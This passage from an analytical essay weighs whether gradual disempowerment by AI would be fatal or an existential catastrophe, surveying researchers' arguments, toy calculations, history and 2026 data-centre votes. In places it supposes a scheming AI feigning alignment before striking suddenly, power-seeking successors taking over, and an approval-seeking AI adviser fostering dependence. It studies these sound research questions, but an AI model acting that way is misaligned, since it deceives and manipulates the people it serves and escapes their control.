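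2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6.

This is a third of what it would be if alignment were already solved. A wins four times in six. One time in six, B wins the race but fails to align its AI, so its people lose control anyway.

More generally, if B delays for *d* months and has a chance *a* of succeeding, its chance of winning is *a* × (3 − *d*) ÷ 6, for delays of up to three months. A second month of work could not raise B's chance, because even if it made success certain, the result would be 1 × 1/6, the same as before. B would do far better by persuading A to wait too, since neither company would then lose its place. Greenblatt says this is possible in principle if A's people care about staying in control, though it might not work.

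So caution can be a serious disadvantage in a race that only one side survives. But Greenblatt doesn't regard this as gradual disempowerment. B's people lose because they couldn't align their AI, or because A's leaders didn't care who ended up in control.

The result also changes if both teams survive. Suppose they start with equal resources, and A's resources keep doubling. The table shows how B's share changes if keeping its people in charge delays it by part of the time one doubling takes.

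| What B gives up | B's share after 1 doubling | After 10 doublings | After 40 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A twelfth of the first doubling period, and nothing afterwards | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| A twelfth of the first period, then half as much each time | 49% | 47% | 47% |
| A twelfth of every doubling period | 49% | 36% | 9% |
| Half of every doubling period | 41% | 3% | 0.0001% |

B loses nearly everything only if the cost recurs, and Greenblatt expects B to pay it once. Even a cost that recurs forever does little harm if it shrinks fast enough, as in the second row.

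Keeping people alive is probably a cost of this shrinking kind. Greenblatt estimates that feeding everyone would take about 1% of the world's output. This share would halve each time the economy doubled. If B put everything else into growth, feeding people would set it back by a total of about 2% of one doubling period, or roughly a week if its resources doubled every year. If people instead insisted on a fixed share of a growing economy, B would grow slightly more slowly forever, although at 1% it would take 100 doublings to halve B's resources relative to A's.

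A small disadvantage from keeping people in charge takes effect slowly, even if it is permanent. Forty doublings would make A about a trillion times richer, and growth might well reach physical limits before then. A proponent who relies on competition between teams therefore needs the disadvantage to be large as well as permanent.

Krueger thinks it could be both. He expects that high-quality checks of an AI's alignment will still take enormous time and resources, even for an AI that is aligned. Trusting it without those checks would be irresponsible, but teams that skip them will move faster. He imagines an obedient AI telling its users that it can build a successor that will win for them if it is aligned, but that has only a 90% chance of being aligned. They may well say yes. If they take the same gamble ten times, the chance that every successor is aligned falls to about 35%, and after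 twenty times it is about 12%.

Greenblatt expects this risk to fall as aligned AIs help align the next generation. If it halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the chance of never having a failure would level off at about 81%. Nobody knows which pattern is more accurate. In either one, people lose control when a successor turns out to be misaligned, so the example supports both Krueger's pessimism and Davidson's description of what would go wrong.

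### Institutions with nobody in charge

Kulveit thinks Davidson and Greenblatt are wrong to picture a state or a large company as controlled by a few dozen people. In his view, the person nominally in charge is often more like a servant of the organisation. He therefore expects AI systems that work for institutions to be aligned with the institutions rather than with their leaders.

Kulveit uses the British crown as an example. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, descends from a chain of organisations that began collecting customs in about the thirteenth century. At first, the king had much influence over the duties and could spend the money. The authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but he no longer sets them or decides how the government spends the money. Kulveit suggests that AI could similarly earn money in the name of human owners who have little say in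 how the money is used.

Kulveit considers two possible arrangements for the United States. If the government's AI systems are loyal to the state, officials will approve what the systems produce and no human will have much real power. If the systems are loyal to particular people, such as the president, the country will have gone from a republic to a personal dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist. His argument makes the critics' scenario, in which some people hold power, seem less natural than they suggest, because someone would have to break the existing rules to become the person the AI obeys.

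Davidson asked what would make the government's AIs loyal to the state rather than to the people running it, and why those people wouldn't anticipate this and change the AIs' goals. He also asked why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people. This last question is the hardest to answer for anyone who predicts that gradual disempowerment would kill people. An AI loyal to a health ministry would try to keep patients alive, whether or not the minister had any real power over it.

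A proponent could answer that organisations often reward something other than their official purpose. A police force that promotes officers for making arrests may get more arrests without making the streets safer, and an AI trained on the same incentives could pursue arrests much further. But legislators can change those incentives today, and would have an urgent reason to if people were dying. An institution could keep killing its citizens only if nobody was able to change its rules.

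The crown is also a poor example of power that ends up with nobody, because the king lost power to other people, namely Parliament and its ministers. The royal family still has its palaces and receives public money every year, so its fate looks more like relative disempowerment than ruin.

Another participant objected that kings didn't lose their power gradually and peacefully. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament's wishes and was beheaded in 1649. His son came back as king on more restricted terms. James II was overthrown in 1688, and his replacement agreed to give up much of the crown's power. Revolutionaries in France beheaded Louis XVI in 1793. Later British kings gave way peacefully when politicians asked them to. On this reading, the equivalent for AI would be violent takeovers in a few countries followed by peaceful surrender in the rest, which is much closer to the traditional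 story of AI takeover.

The history also partly supports Kulveit. No British monarch has refused to approve an act of Parliament since 1708, and the power faded through disuse, without another civil war. But everyone knew what had happened to earlier kings, and Parliament was a rival group with soldiers, money and a strong wish to govern. A peaceful transfer to AI would also need a rival group that wanted to govern. If that group were AI systems, they would be seeking power, and if it were people, humans would still be in charge.

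Ideas also weakened the monarchy. The same participant pointed out that most of the best writers were not aristocrats, and kings and nobles who read them were sometimes sincerely persuaded to give up power. AI systems that wrote the most engaging books and films could have a similar effect. But the court of Louis XVI put up with Voltaire's hostile opinions partly because few royalists were as funny. If AI makes wit cheap, a little money might pay for equally entertaining arguments on the human side. The participant guessed that 1% of the spending on AI content could be enough.

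### Leaders who sell the future

Krueger finds it quite easy to imagine leaders losing power without a technical failure of alignment. A leader might accept a deal that brings a hundred years of wealth and power, after which the AI takes over and does what it wants. As more leaders accept such deals, it becomes harder for the rest to refuse, because even a leader who cares about the distant future has to survive the next few decades of competition.

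A little impatience is enough to make such a deal attractive. If a leader values each year 3% less than the year before, everything after the first century counts for only about 5% of the value of the whole future. A deal that made the first hundred years 6% better would seem worth it, even if the leader lost everything afterwards.

Davidson replied that this story does involve misalignment, since the leader could otherwise hand over power to an AI that represented the leader's interests. Krueger disagreed, saying that people face trade-offs and often choose the short-term option. He worries that some will knowingly build power-seeking AIs and give them power, even when they could build safer ones. His main objection, however, is that he expects the safest systems to perform much worse than the alternatives, so competition would stop people from using a solution to alignment even after someone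 had found it.

Both are partly right. The leader in Krueger's story gets exactly the deal they asked for, so the AI has not disobeyed anyone. But the AI that takes over at the end has goals that no human shares, and researchers would ordinarily call that misaligned. Human impatience causes the outcome, but the final danger is the same as in an AI takeover. Leaders might also be less impatient if medicine let them live for centuries. Davidson expects that people in such a future would know they had long lives ahead of them, and that most would refuse a bargain that ends in their deaths.

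### If some people keep control

If the critics are right, a small number of people will end up owning or commanding nearly everything. Greenblatt doesn't think this should reassure the typical person, even though those few could keep everyone else alive with a small share of their resources.

Whether the owners would support the rest of humanity might depend on how many owners there were. If each independently had a 10% chance of being willing to help, the chance that nobody helped would be 90% with one owner, 12% with twenty, and about 0.003% with a hundred. Real owners influence one another, so the true chance would fall more slowly. Several owners might also compete, and one critic of Greenblatt worried that a country which supported its people would lose to one that spent everything on power. The sums above suggest that keeping people alive would cost too little to decide such a race,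 but a panicked ruler might cut the spending anyway.

One defender of the 2025 paper pointed out that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, and argued that this is because the governments needed them. The Khmer Rouge, one exception, depended on farm labour and still caused the deaths of roughly a fifth or more of Cambodia's population in under four years. A regime's need for its people therefore doesn't fully protect them, but a similar regime that needed nobody would have one less reason to stop. The defender also expected many rulers to eventually find some kind of successor more appealing than ordinary humans who use up land and energy. This is Critch's successionism, except that these rulers would have no rivals to overrule them.

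If a small group of people held power, the outcome could be a catastrophe for nearly everyone alive without being extinction, since the rulers would survive. This outcome is usually called power concentration, and preventing it would take different measures from preventing gradual disempowerment.

| Who holds power at the end | Usual name | What would put everyone else in danger | What might prevent it |
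|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems with goals of their own | AI takeover | The AIs want the resources people use, or see people as a threat | Better alignment, and ways to detect and stop disobedient AI |
| A small group of people | Power concentration | The rulers no longer need anyone else and may not care about them | Limits on who can command powerful AI, and wider ownership of it |
| Institutions that no human can redirect | Gradual disempowerment | The institutions reward something other than human welfare | Keeping people able to change the rules and overrule AI decisions |

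Davidson suggests that a government could spread ownership by taxing AI, giving everyone some of the money, and requiring them by law to invest it and spend only the returns. A $200,000 stake earning 5% a year would pay its owner $10,000 a year, without an annual vote on whether to support people who can't find work. This would protect people from a neglectful government better than from a hostile one, which could repeal the law or confiscate the investments.

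Some proponents partly accept the critics' classification. Duvenaud, for example, has written that gradual disempowerment is "perhaps a subset or extension of the alignment problem". He credits Greenblatt and others with the point that AI agents aligned to one person or organisation would at some stage start working on the problem for whoever they serve. The people who command such agents would then have a good chance of keeping their power, and everyone else would depend on whether those people wanted to protect them.

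## Would people notice and stop the decline before it became fatal?

A slow decline gives people time to react. An abrupt takeover might leave them a few hours, but if wages and votes lost their influence over thirty years, Americans would have seven presidential elections in which to respond. Anyone who predicts that the decline ends in mass death has to explain why people wouldn't use that time to stop it.

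### A society that fights back

Jedlička expects people to organise long before the end, and thinks the gradual accounts never explain why they wouldn't. His August 2026 paper closely examines two of these accounts, the one by Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh's story of accumulating harms. He finds that both contain only positive feedback, which strengthens itself, as when profits from automation fund lobbying to protect it. Negative feedback counteracts a change. For example, layoffs might lead to strikes, strikes to new laws, and new laws to fewer layoffs. A scenario with only positive feedback will get worse almost however it begins, because its author has left out whatever could stop it.

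Jedlička traces the omission to technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic while society adapts. He proposes several social mechanisms that could redirect the process.

One factor is how people interpret events. They act on what they believe is happening, so a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. Likewise, whether the public blames AI for a round of layoffs may matter more than whether AI caused them.

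Beliefs can then turn into organised action, which Jedlička calls mobilisation, and that provokes counter-mobilisation. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the AI industry, facing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost their work or autonomy. The loyalists would have more money, but the workers AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation were.

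Jedlička's historical examples are the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death and sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and the machines spread despite the revolt. The Swing rioters did better, since many farmers were slow to bring the threshing machines back. Jedlička admits that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. These cases are good evidence that people will resist, but they give much less reason to think the resistance will succeed.

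The Luddites also had advantages that later rebels might lack. Their employers still needed workers, and the soldiers sent against them were humans who could have refused. Jedlička complains that Kulveit and colleagues barely discuss conflict and assume that security forces equipped with AI will keep any revolution in check. That assumption may be reasonable late in the process, but in earlier years a strike can still close a factory and a government still needs its police, so a revolt's chances depend heavily on when it happens.

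Early decisions can also be hard to reverse, which Jedlička calls lock-in. An act of Parliament set the width of British railway tracks in 1846, and changing it later would have meant rebuilding the network. He expects early choices about how companies train and govern AI to have similarly lasting effects on later systems. Lock-in could preserve human influence or make its loss harder to reverse. A country that gave people a veto over AI decisions in the first few years might keep it out of habit, while one that automated its courts first might find it too expensive to go back.

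Differences between regimes affect the final step more directly. Kulveit and colleagues predict a global loss of control, but Jedlička expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. He thinks Europe's stronger welfare systems and workers' rights might absorb the shock better. If ten large regions each had an independent 80% chance of losing control for good, the chance that all ten would lose it would be only about 11%, and one region that kept control could shelter people from the rest. But the regions' fates wouldn't be independent, because a region that kept people in charge might fall behind competitors that didn't.

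Jedlička's last two mechanisms come from psychology. Attachment could make people defend AI. He cites Nozawa and colleagues, who studied children at home with robots that couldn't speak but could offer touch and warmth. The children bonded with the robots within days and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. Reactance, the determination to regain a freedom that someone seems to be taking away, could make people resist AI instead. A child brought up partly by AI might grow up to defend it or to rebel against it, and Jedlička doesn't predict which is more common.

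He combines these ideas in what he calls a "social singularity". The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI progress becomes so fast that it transforms society. A social singularity could come first, if people expected that point strongly enough to change how companies develop AI or how governments control it. A forecast could then be useful by preventing what it predicts. For example, if the 2025 paper frightened enough voters into protecting human control, gradual disempowerment might never happen.

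None of this makes the future safe. Jedlička predicts major conflict, perhaps including revolutions, and says nobody can know how it would end. A government that crushed an uprising might come out stronger and delay change for decades, or fix its society's course permanently. He allows that a decline could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out, and that AI systems might attempt a takeover regardless of public opinion. He also warns that earlier escapes don't guarantee that people would be as lucky against something cleverer than themselves.

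His paper makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but it also makes war or dictatorship seem more likely. He doesn't estimate how much more likely, or say when resistance would overcome lock-in or loyalty.

### Asking the AI

Greenblatt argues that people could stop the decline without an uprising. He expects shareholders and officials who want to keep their positions to ask an AI what is likely to happen before a company or government adopts a new way of running itself. If the AI predicts that all humans will lose power, he expects them to choose something else. This requires an AI that is aligned with its user and wise enough to give a useful answer. He is very sceptical that people with such an AI would never ask it or would ignore its answer.

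Greenblatt concedes that advice may be less useful when people can solve a problem only by acting together. Even if an AI had warned the hundred fishing companies that they were emptying the sea, each would still have gained by taking a bigger catch.

Krueger objected that consulting humans would be far too slow. When AI systems can simulate a meeting in seconds, he said, an organisation that waits hours or weeks for people to decide will not survive. Greenblatt replied that he meant the AIs could run the organisation from day to day while its owners occasionally checked whether the arrangement still served them. That seems right, since even a careful yearly review would slow a company very little. But it doesn't answer Krueger's other worry, that leaders who heed a warning will lose their positions to leaders who don't.

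Kulveit asked who the "we" doing the asking would be. He imagined a wise and helpful AI politely telling a user that society is on a path to gradual disempowerment and that only a massive reform of government can prevent it. The AI then says it can't advise on anything that might destabilise the government, because this would be illegal and government-aligned overseers are monitoring it, and offers advice on mental health instead.

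The user in this joke has an accurate forecast but no way to act on it. Most citizens could expect much the same, but a president or the owner of an AI company might get a franker answer. Kulveit would say that even they mostly serve the institutions they lead. He also doubts that today's AI systems are aligned with individual people at all, or that anyone is seriously trying to align them that way.

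Kulveit went further and said that the idea of an AI both wise and aligned with one person is incoherent. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls a similar difficulty the "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". Roughly, an AI that does what people want can't supply much more wisdom than they are willing to accept. His examples are price controls in Venezuela and testing for COVID-19.

Venezuela began fixing the prices of basic foods in 2003. Where the legal price was below the cost of production, farmers and shops had little reason to sell, and the shelves emptied. Economists had predicted this and kept warning about it, but the government kept the controls for well over a decade. In February 2020, the official American coronavirus test was faulty, and federal rules kept most other laboratories from using their own. Laboratories protested, and regulators relaxed the rules at the end of the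 month. Both governments already had good advice, so it is hard to see what a clever AI would have added.

The American mistake lasted only weeks, however, while the Venezuelan one lasted years. One participant in the discussion suggested that much of the apparent foolishness in such cases is really a conflict of values. Officials who could buy goods at the legal price and resell them at the market price profited from the shortages, and better advice wouldn't have changed their minds.

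In both of Byrnes's examples, people in power ignored a danger that fell mostly on others. Venezuela's leaders didn't go hungry. For everyone to die, every powerful person would have to ignore a warning about their own death, or hear it too late. The examples therefore explain how most people could be ruined better than they explain how everyone could be killed. They also don't refute Greenblatt's main claim, which requires only that some people ask, listen and keep their power. More than seven million Venezuelans left the country, but people in a worldwide decline would have nowhere to go.

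The advice might also be bad. Another participant expected companies to build AI systems that excel at profitable work but are weaker at other things, perhaps including foreseeing gradual disempowerment. An AI can learn to program because a computer can check within seconds whether a program runs, but nobody can check a thirty-year forecast about a society until the thirty years have passed. Some people reply that if AI systems as capable as humans can't see the problem, humans couldn't have seen it either. But humans might have stopped looking for themselves by then. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) proves in a mathematical model that an AI adviser rewarded for approval can gain from making a person more dependent on it, and that greater dependence can only reduce what the person is able to guarantee for themselves.

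### Disempowerment spirals

Oberman's adviser weakens the judgment a person would need in order to stop relying on it. Raymond Douglas, who signs his online essays Raymond D, thinks most existential catastrophes would involve a similar process on a larger scale. *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) offers a possible explanation for why people don't just stop something once it gets bad enough. They may be in a disempowerment spiral, a feedback loop in which a threat reduces its victim's capacity to respond to it.

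Their main example is a criminal gang that slowly takes control of a city. The gang frightens witnesses, bribes the police and builds a reputation that keeps opponents quiet. Each success makes the next one easier, and the gang never has to defeat the city in open battle.

Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt divide the capacity to respond into reasoning (noticing a problem and working out what would help), implementation (having the means to do it) and coordination (being able to act together). Gradual disempowerment could damage all three. If AI systems write most of the news, voters may not learn what is happening to them. If people have no wages, they can't pay for a campaign. If each person spends the evening with a different AI companion, they may struggle to agree.

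A spiral has a critical threshold, after which the victim can't recover without outside help. It usually comes long before the victim is powerless. Some invented numbers show why. Let *P* be the size of a problem, on a scale where 100 would use up a society's whole capacity to respond. The problem grows by 20% a year, and each year people remove an amount equal to 5% of their remaining capacity, which is 100 − *P*. Next year's problem is then

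1.20*P* − 0.05 × (100 − *P*) = 1.25*P* − 5.

At *P* = 20, the problem stays the same size. A society that starts at *P* = 19 eliminates the problem in 14 years, while one that starts at *P* = 21 has no capacity left after 20 years. The two would look almost the same in the first few years, and the second still has 79% of its capacity when the decline begins.

Jedlička in effect objects that the 5% wouldn't stay fixed, because frightened people try harder. Suppose alarm doubles it to 10%. The threshold then rises to about 33, and the society that started at 21 can still save itself if the alarm comes in year 11, but not in year 12. Whether people stop this kind of decline depends on whether alarm grows faster than damage, and no general argument can settle that.

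Some readers of the essay were confident that people would become alarmed and respond. One pointed out that few people worried about airport security before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that the American government overreacted afterwards. On this view, societies fight back when something hurts them, as animals do. This reader was more afraid of a threat that went from no damage to total damage in a day. Another thought that the public's existing distrust of AI would turn into action once AI's power was obvious, so an AI that wanted control would do better to pretend to be aligned and then strike suddenly. That is a good reason for a scheming AI to avoid the gradual route, but gradual disempowerment does not involve an AI planning to take control.

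A third reader compared the process to European colonialism, which took centuries but depended on a few quick conquests, such as those of Cortés and Pizarro. If AI follows the same pattern, people may survive the slow part, and the danger comes from sudden events that they would recognise as attacks.

Other commenters in the discussion explain why people might never notice the decline. Disempowerment can feel like empowerment. Someone who types a sentence and gets back a film or a research report feels more capable than ever and sees no sign of an attack, though the AI has supplied almost every detail. An organisation may also not know whether it still has a power until it tries to use it. A government that hasn't raised taxes on AI companies for ten years may assume that it still can, and learn only in an emergency that it can't.

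The spiral plausibly explains why people might fail to reverse a loss of influence, which is the third link in the chain, but it doesn't explain the fourth. HIV, another of the essay's examples, destroys the immune system, but patients usually die of infections that a healthy body would have fought off. Similarly, something would still have to destroy a society that had lost its capacity to respond, such as heat, war or hunger, and each of those has the difficulties already described. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt themselves say that not every spiral ends with the death of its host.

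They also suggest that most existential risks would follow this pattern, though they write, "We don't have a tight argument". They reason that people now have a fair amount of control over their surroundings, so if things went very wrong, people must have lost some of it, and that it is easier to think of stories where this happens gradually. This argument applies to almost any catastrophe that people would have wanted to prevent, from AI takeover to the breakdown of international relations, so calling gradual disempowerment a spiral does little to show that it would be deadly.

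The idea is most useful against the objection that people would deal with some dangers because they are so cheap to fix. If factories released a gas that could make the planet uninhabitable but cost little to capture, a healthy society would stop them. A society far into a spiral might not notice the gas, or might be unable to make the factories' owners obey. The easily fixed problem would then become fatal, though only if the owners and their AI advisers also failed to act.

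Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt conclude that researchers should pay less attention to how things end, since the critical threshold comes earlier. This is sensible advice for preventing a disaster, but judging how bad the disaster would be still requires an account of how it ends.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar spiral inside government. Officials come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more to AI. People then lose the skills they would need to challenge its decisions, until they can no longer do so and the loss is irreversible. The first steps are easy to believe, but the last needs more support. People who have forgotten how to run a tax office may still be able to vote to replace it, and lost skills can sometimes be relearned.

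### Resistance in 2026

In 2026, Americans fought over data centres, which house the computers AI runs on. A July poll found that opposition to having one nearby had grown since January among voters across the political spectrum (Parks, *Data center popularity low across the political spectrum*, 2026). By October, nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed new ones (Cawley, *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US*, 2026).

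The pressure came from the public. In *American opposition to AI grows* (2026), Alexander quotes a Democratic pollster who told the New York Times that it was "very much a bottom up, organic movement", and recalls his own state representative saying that residents had alerted her to the issue. The Fulcrum's *Red states, blue states, same fight* (2026) describes how some communities tried to remove local officials from office. Bonatesta reported in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (2026) that voters favoured limits in all but one of the 41 local contests on 3 November. They approved 27 measures, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones, though others only recorded opposition.

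This fits Jedlička's picture better than that of a passive public. People from both parties organised before AI had taken most of their jobs, and they changed local law. Any damage AI had already done to their ability to coordinate wasn't enough to stop them. But proponents expect the worst damage after AI has replaced most human work, so an early success is weak evidence that people could repeat it later.

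Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, local control and the speed of the AI build-out as the voters' reasons. A household can see a higher electricity price on its next bill, but it gets no similar notice when the government comes to depend on taxes from AI companies instead of taxes on wages. People may therefore react strongly to the visible effects of AI and hardly at all to the loss of influence.

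Local bans are also easy to get around, because a company needs only one willing town. Suppose it approaches twenty towns and each has an 80% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts is about 99%. The same calculation makes differences between regions reassuring, but here it means that voters who want to stop the company will probably fail.

So far, these votes fall short of a social singularity. They affect where companies put their computers but don't limit what anyone may use AI for. An accountancy firm in a town that has banned data centres can still replace its staff with AI that runs in another state.

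## Would permanent loss of control be a catastrophe even if everyone survived?

Suppose that no law ever stops firms and governments from replacing people with AI, and people lose their influence for good. Suppose also that the forecasts of hunger, heat and war turn out to be wrong, and everyone lives at least as comfortably as today. Kulveit and colleagues would still count this as an existential catastrophe. They argue that even then the result would be "an enormous loss of human potential", because humanity could no longer direct economic resources towards goals it had chosen.

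If they are right, the catastrophe happens when people become permanently powerless, whether or not anyone dies later, so nobody has to tell Roger the story he asked for. Kulveit and colleagues make this point in a single sentence, with a reference to Ord.

1. Gradual disempowerment would leave people unable to direct most of the world's resources.
2. People would never regain that ability.
3. Most of humanity's potential lies in what people could achieve by directing those resources.
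4. Anything that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential is an existential catastrophe.
5. Gradual disempowerment would therefore be an existential catastrophe, even if everyone lived well.

The fourth line is roughly Ord's definition, but a critic can dispute any of the first three.

Kulveit and colleagues are less severe about culture. They imagine a world where AI makes most of the entertainment and fills in as friend, adviser and therapist, and they call this outcome "not obviously bad in and of itself", though people would find it harder to steer culture away from harmful ideas. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever while their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. (Many of these peoples also lost their land by force, so the comparison makes marginal status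 look gentler than it was.)

The two judgments seem to differ because the AI systems are doing different things. In the cultural example they still make songs and films for people, while in the economic one nearly all activity ends up serving calculations that no human understands or cares about. This suggests that losing control is bad mainly because of how the resources are then used, and a critic can question whether they would be used for anything so worthless.

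### What people would have lost

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) shows that we confuse two kinds of power if we infer that people must lose power when AI systems gain it. One is power over other people, the ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't. When somebody has this kind of power illegitimately, somebody else is worse off. The other is the power to do things. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and can do more, but so can the patients who recover. AI systems could gain an enormous amount of this second kind of power without taking any from people.

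Bales distinguishes three ways in which people could still lose out. They suffer domination if AI systems illegitimately control what they do. They suffer incapacitation if they can no longer build good lives, for instance because they can't get food or form friendships. They suffer disenfranchisement if humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. Bales writes about AI systems that seize power, but the distinctions apply equally when people give power away.

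In the comfortable future, people suffer only disenfranchisement. In Bales's example, people keep most of the Earth's resources and AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way. People run their own affairs but have no say in almost everything else that happens. This might happen if the AIs cared slightly about human welfare, or if people had weapons so destructive that the Earth wasn't worth fighting over. Bales acknowledges that some readers would not call this disempowerment, and he leaves the question partly open because he thinks the right word depends on how bad the situation is.

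He also explains when disenfranchisement would turn into something worse. An AI that only has to advise on one stock trade in the next minute needs few resources. But an AI that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, could always use more land and energy, and might eventually take what people need to live. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will have such goals. He adds that a great many systems that each use few resources could have the same effect, as a plague of locusts can strip a field although each insect eats little. Gradual disempowerment is closer to this case than to that of a single AI with unlimited goals.

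### Whether the loss would be permanent

Many institutions in history have turned on their own people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that all of them still depended on human beings, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. Institutions that ran on AI would not have this weakness. That is a good reason to expect bad institutions to last longer than they used to, but not to expect them to last forever, because AI-run institutions could fail for other reasons.

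William MacAskill and Guive Assadi give a better argument for permanence in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They think this century might bring several moments of effectively permanent lock-in. A handover of control to AI could be one, along with the founding of a world government, decisions about the legal rights of digital minds, and the division of resources in space.

Whether a loss of control is permanent could depend more on who settles space first than on how long any government on Earth lasts. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill explain that the first wave of settlement beyond the solar system would capture essentially all the resources that anyone from Earth will ever have. Suppose people lost control for 10,000 years and then recovered it. If the Earth stays habitable for another 500 million years, they would have lost 0.002% of their remaining time here,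 which is hardly a permanent loss of potential. But if AI-run companies had claimed every reachable galaxy in the meantime, people would get back only their own planet.

Bales mentions one way people might get some freedom back. AI systems would have most reason to control people when the systems were strong enough to do so but could still benefit from human labour or be harmed by human resistance. He calls this range of abilities a Goldilocks zone. AIs that outgrew it might leave people alone, which would end the domination but not restore human influence over the rest of civilisation.

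### A millionth of the universe

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI risk on the forum LessWrong, thinks people may well end up both comfortable and permanently powerless. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he calls this a likely outcome if AI soon becomes able to develop new technology without human help.

Nesov expects people to live in comfort because very advanced AI systems would have no use for them. Animals suffer on factory farms as a side effect of what farmers want from them, and AIs that wanted nothing from people would have no such reason to make people's lives worse. The AIs would only need enough goodwill to give up very little for people's sake. Nesov compares this to people discovering a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. He thinks most of us wouldn't let it die out if we could save it safely by giving up almost nothing. He suggests that AIs might pick up a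 similar attitude from the human writing they learn from.

The same AIs would keep nearly everything else. Nesov estimates that a civilisation from Earth could reach about 4 billion galaxies. With a tiny share of them, people could live wonderfully for a very long time, but they could never become as capable as the AIs in charge. With fewer stored resources to use after the stars burn out, their civilisation would also have to shrink or end sooner.

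An example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose people keep a millionth of the reachable resources, or about 4,000 galaxies, and all live well. If each galaxy has 100 billion stars, and one star in a thousand supports 10 billion people, then 4 × 10²¹ people can be alive at once, 500 billion times today's population.

| What is measured | Result | Is most of the value missing? |
|---|---|---|
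| Share of people who live well | 100% | No |
| Number of good human lives, compared with today | 500 billion times as many | No |
| Share of reachable resources that people direct | 0.0001% | Yes |
| Number of good human lives, compared with the most possible | 0.0001% | Yes |
| The same, if extra lives add less and less value | Over 99.99999% of the maximum | No |

This outcome is the best thing that has ever happened if measured by lives lived well, but a loss of 99.9999%, almost as bad as extinction, if measured by resources under human direction. The second and fourth rows are based on the same lives and differ only because one uses the present as its baseline and the other uses what might have been.

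The last row uses a rule that puts a ceiling on value, as some of the theories that MacAskill and Assadi discuss do. If *N* is the number of good lives at one time, let their value be

*N* / (*N* + 100 billion).

Under this rule, a hundred billion good lives have half of the greatest possible value, and 4 × 10²¹ good lives have practically all of it. Someone who accepts the rule can therefore agree that people would lose nearly the whole universe but deny that the loss would be important.

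We can test which rule a person really believes by asking which gambles they would take. Moorhouse and MacAskill define how good a future is by the gambles that would be worth taking for it. Anyone who values futures strictly in proportion to resources should give up the 4,000 galaxies for a gamble with a two-in-a-million chance of getting all 4 billion and immediate extinction otherwise. Most people would probably refuse at once.

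MacAskill and Assadi report a similar intuition about what they call common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion happy and free people live in peace on a restored Earth, or beyond it if they choose. To them, no future seems good enough to justify giving up this utopia for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

Neither pair of writers treats the intuition as decisive. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a flourishing galaxy could be worth billions of times as much as a single flourishing solar system, and that people in a small, happy future might never notice what was missing. They also find it surprisingly hard to construct a moral theory on which a nearly ideal future is easy to reach. So the view that keeping only a millionth of the universe would be a catastrophe has serious defenders, but most people who worry about AI have never knowingly adopted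 it.

One commenter on Nesov's post called the arrangement fragile, arguing that people would die out if AI systems valued them slightly less and would be given a share of power if AI systems valued them slightly more. The range between those outcomes may be wider than this suggests. If Greenblatt is right, protecting people would take less than a billionth of the reachable resources. People would then survive without much influence if AIs were willing to use anywhere from a billionth to, say, a tenth of those resources on them, which is a hundred-million-fold range.

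### What people would have done with control

Potential is what people could achieve, which may be far more than they would achieve. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the difference with a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future has only 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of the greatest possible value, because a low score on any one factor makes the whole product low.

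Suppose the expected value is that 3% if people keep control, and AI systems in control would average 0.4 on each factor instead of 0.5. The expected value under AI control would be 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Losing control would then remove two thirds of the value people could realistically have hoped for, but only two percentage points of the value of the best possible future. Kulveit and colleagues don't say which comparison they have in mind. If they mean the best possible future, people will probably miss most of its value even if they keep control.

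The difference matters most if a few people keep control, as Davidson and Greenblatt expect. On Bales's definition, humanity isn't disenfranchised even if civilisation follows the whims of a single human dictator, because a human still decides. Someone could therefore hold that nothing existential has been lost while any human remains in charge, since that person could still choose to use the universe well.

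MacAskill and Assadi point out that a permanent dictator could make the future almost anything from the best possible to the worst. That is a very thin kind of potential, because the dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it for fear of a change of heart. They count a global totalitarian regime that nobody ever escapes as an existential catastrophe, even though humans would run it. Conversely, Bales notes that the world may be better off when a cruel dictator loses control of society, even though a human has lost power. Who holds control is therefore at best a rough guide to how much value the future will contain.

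### Whose potential counts

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, disputes the assumption made so far that resources are wasted if people don't direct them. On 30 January 2025, in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, he argued that gradual and peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view.

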